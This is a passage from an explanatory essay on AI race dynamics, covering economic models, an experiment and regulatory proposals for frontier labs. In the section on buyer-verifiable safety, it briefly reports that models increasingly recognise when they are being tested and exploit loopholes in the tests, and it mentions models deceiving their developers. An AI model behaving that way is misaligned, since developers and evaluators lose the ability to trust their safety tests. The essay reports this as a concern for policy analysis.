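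Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams will each choose 0.2, which raises that chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams will choose complete safety.

If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any more would risk losing to the team behind. With two teams, the average chance of disaster rises to 67%, since the leader takes hardly any precautions when its rival is close.

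This model assumes the good brakes argument is false, because it subtracts all safety from a team's score. It shows how strongly a race would push teams to cut safety if safety always slowed them down, but not whether safety does slow them down.

It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That makes the danger a weak deterrent. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when each player decides to deploy. If a disaster would hurt a lab just as much when a rival caused it, the risk gives the lab no reason to let the rival go first. Such a shared catastrophe is a more extreme version of the accident that costs the rivals 24 weeks.

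Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, vary how much performance labs must give up for safety. The labs in their model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A number called theta sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. When theta is high, labs must give up a lot of performance for safety. When it is near or below zero, they give up little or none, which may be true if customers only buy safe products, as in the paper's example of self-driving cars.

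In one version of the model, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If a lab doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% when theta is 0.5. They worsen by 29% when theta is 2, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. When the labs are alike, cheaper computing power therefore makes this race safer if theta is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1.

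Subsidies also have mixed effects. A small subsidy to one lab can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one makes it safer, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can afford to spend heavily on safety. Subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety.

Jensen and colleagues expect safety to cost more when a company extends a product to new conditions, such as taking a self-driving car from highways to city streets. Waymo had trouble going the other way, when cars that did well in cities drove into closed freeway lanes. A frontier lab also extends its product to new conditions when it lets its agents work on harder tasks with less supervision. Theta is therefore probably higher for a lab's newest uses than for its established products, where the quality route works best.

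### Moving at the speed of safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which the good brakes argument can hold. Two firms each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the maximum. Safety research advances at a constant speed between these. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

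If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable but racing forever is not. If it is moderate, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Better safety research adds speed here only if the firms were holding back to begin with. When two firms start level and both pace themselves, they advance exactly as fast as safety research does. If safety research speeds up from half the maximum speed to 0.9 of it, so do they. But two firms that are racing are already at full speed, so better safety research makes them safer without making them faster, just as better brakes don't speed up a car limited by its engine.

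Faster safety research also makes it easier for rival labs to hold back. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. When safety research moves at half the maximum speed, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5, and constant racing stops being stable above 1. When safety research moves at 0.9 of the maximum speed, those thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up less by waiting.

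When risk is moderate, both firms may prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In another example, the leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less profit than if it had raced throughout, a small loss but enough to make it race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder still. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, until it releases the model, and safety research moves at half the firm's maximum speed. If the firm races in secret while its rival keeps pace with safety research, it can gain a lead of three months' work at full speed before the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators track unreleased models. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information made the race in their model more dangerous, but the teams in that model choose only once and can't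 respond to each other. In a longer race, a firm has a reason not to cheat if its rival would notice and start racing too.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers firms that can't restart after they stop. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't monitor each other well, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research costs labs nothing and advances regardless of what they do. Its model can show that labs which hold back will benefit from better safety research, but not that any one lab should pay for it.

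In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build AGI, an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share of its spending each puts into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

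In the model, if one firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, Jared Kaplan's reason was that competitors would go on "blazing ahead", nearly the opposite of what the model predicts. The model may overestimate how much rivals would slow down, or Anthropic's promise may not have been credible enough to influence them. Either way, a firm in the model gains from its commitment because the race becomes safer, not because it reaches AGI sooner.

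### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. The paper models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

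| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race, 5% for safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, 25% for safety | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule, 5% for safety | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, 5% for safety, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In this model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require. This is partly because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, but mostly because it could lose the prize by delaying. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one from binding all three labs to the rule.

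Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% makes the race both safer and faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, and Gan's formula for research speed implies that the takeoff period shortens from 18 months to about 16. With more safety research, another month of delay reduces the danger by less, so the labs put more into capability research. This is an example of the engineering route in a race. But if the labs kept the 25% share and also followed a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be only 4.1%.

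The extra speed is hard to believe, though. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research has none left to serve customers. The labs in Gan's model can do this because their payoff doesn't depend on serving customers, but a real lab needs the revenue. The model also can't be used to test the permission route, because it has no customers who might buy more from a safer lab.

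A version with more productive safety research is easier to believe. If safety research yields 25% more, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. They give up about a quarter of the added safety for speed.

These figures come from illustrative inputs, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the 50% research share in advance and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose that share. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, and only the 69 months is a result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage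 points instead of 69. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

### How people and developers choose

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

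If two players both chose safe development for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. If both always chose unsafe development, each would earn 68, but with a 90% maximum risk they could expect to keep only about 7. Players in that version still often chose unsafe development, about as often as players with a 60% maximum, although the researchers had predicted a difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

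Players responded more to each other. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect of race position after two safe choices narrowly reached statistical significance in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and missed it in the other. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

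The experiment can't show whether safety adds speed, because safe development was slower by design. But it casts some doubt on the setback route, which depends on companies responding to their own risk of an accident. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may respond to that risk more than online volunteers do, and they also have rivals to watch.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two kinds of developer. One worries about safety as much as an outside researcher does, but has to hurry because of a rival. The other worries less, but makes concessions to people who care more, such as employees who might quit. Either kind may choose the measures that remove the most danger for the least loss of usefulness.

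Suppose a developer will accept a total slowdown of 10% for safety, and researchers find a way to halve the slowdown its safeguards cause. It could keep the same safeguards and cut the slowdown to 5%, or add safeguards until the slowdown is 10% again. A developer that has conceded a fixed slowdown to its employees will add safeguards, so it gains protection rather than speed.

Developers don't always choose so efficiently. If they are responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, they will choose whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces the danger most. This is a problem for the permission route, because a lab may gain permission with a safeguard that is easy to explain and get little credit for a better one that outsiders can't evaluate.

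### Five conditions

The break-even test and these models suggest five conditions under which a racing lab gains speed from safety. The lab doesn't need all five, but the more that hold, the stronger its selfish reason to do safety work.

- Risk or distrust is the binding constraint, so the lab would go faster if its models were safer.
- Setbacks fall mainly on the careless lab.
- Buyers can verify that one lab's models are safer than another's.
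- Safety work is quick compared with the lab's lead.
- A release gate binds every lab.

A lab could gain speed from safety if risk or distrust were limiting its deployment, which was partly true in 2026. Anthropic held back new models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful models were too dangerous to release. But distrust doesn't seem to have held back most buyers of the models already on sale, since Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in one quarter.

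**Setbacks for the careless lab.** The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit this condition well, because Anthropic found similar faults in its own models and paused some training too. OpenAI's lead depends on the difference between the two labs' setbacks, which may have been close to zero. California has sued only OpenAI, so the setbacks could still become more uneven.

Ordinary faults are more likely to hurt one lab alone, because its customers can leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also predicts that they will neglect catastrophes, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe would hurt every lab, so it would not meet this condition at all.

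**Safety that buyers can check.** A company can try an AI agent for a month and count its mistakes, but the trial won't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon or deceive its developers. Experts also find this hard to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Buyers therefore have reason to doubt a good result. Evaluators who work inside a lab can learn more than a test shows, but Anthropic's have only recently started, and buyers would still have to trust their judgement.

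**Safety work that fits within the lead.** Six weeks is a lot to lose in such a close race, but the time actually lost may be much shorter. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and it concerns general progress, not the release date of the next model. If a delay does set a lab back three days, it only has to cut the chance of a 30-week setback by about 1.4 percentage points to save as much time, on average, as it loses.

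Some safety problems may take far longer to solve than any lab's lead would last. Lifland believes making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei seems more optimistic. If Lifland is right, no lab could do the most important safety work alone and still be ahead when it finished.

### A gate for every lab

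Requiring every lab to pass the same safety tests before release would do the most to make safety an advantage in a race. Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day, and the law requires both to pass these tests. The lab with better safety engineers needs four weeks to make its model pass and the other needs eight, so the first lab releases four weeks earlier. Without the law, a careless lab could release at once, four weeks ahead of the lab with better safety engineers.

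No such gate existed in the United States at the end of 2026. On 29 September, the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned
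- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it includes a line that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up, and the race doesn't slow. In the same model, the accord's audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work.

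People who make the good brakes argument might welcome an agreement that requires safety but doesn't limit speed. The agreement could help the labs through the permission route if audits reassured customers. But it doesn't require labs to publish the audit results, so customers may learn little about which lab is safer.

Amodei wants a law that goes further. His outline, published in November, has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Labs would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the danger to the public was unacceptable.

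The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Like the 14-day version Anthropic is trying out, the wait has a fixed length, so this part of the law wouldn't reward a lab for being good at safety. It would only stop rivals from gaining on a lab that chose to wait.

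Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. He estimates that if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if labs kept to it throughout. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, while Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

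Other critics object to who is asking for regulation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), the Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from the rules. The political scientist Dave Karpf had earlier raised a similar point about Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

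The suspicion is reasonable, because an equal delay for everyone would preserve the leader's lead. But if "significantly more capable" means more capable than any previous model, only the leading lab would have to wait, and its rivals would catch up. Even if critics are right that the proposal is self-interested, that doesn't make it a bad one. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, firms may support common rules because the rules free them from pressure to sacrifice safety.

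Congress has not passed any of this, and Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so it could reduce American labs' lead over them.

Mandatory tests and the power to block models that fail them are the parts of Amodei's outline that could let a lab move faster by being safer, but they are also the hardest to get right. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still poor. If the tests are unreliable, the first lab allowed to deploy may be the one best at passing tests rather than the safest one.
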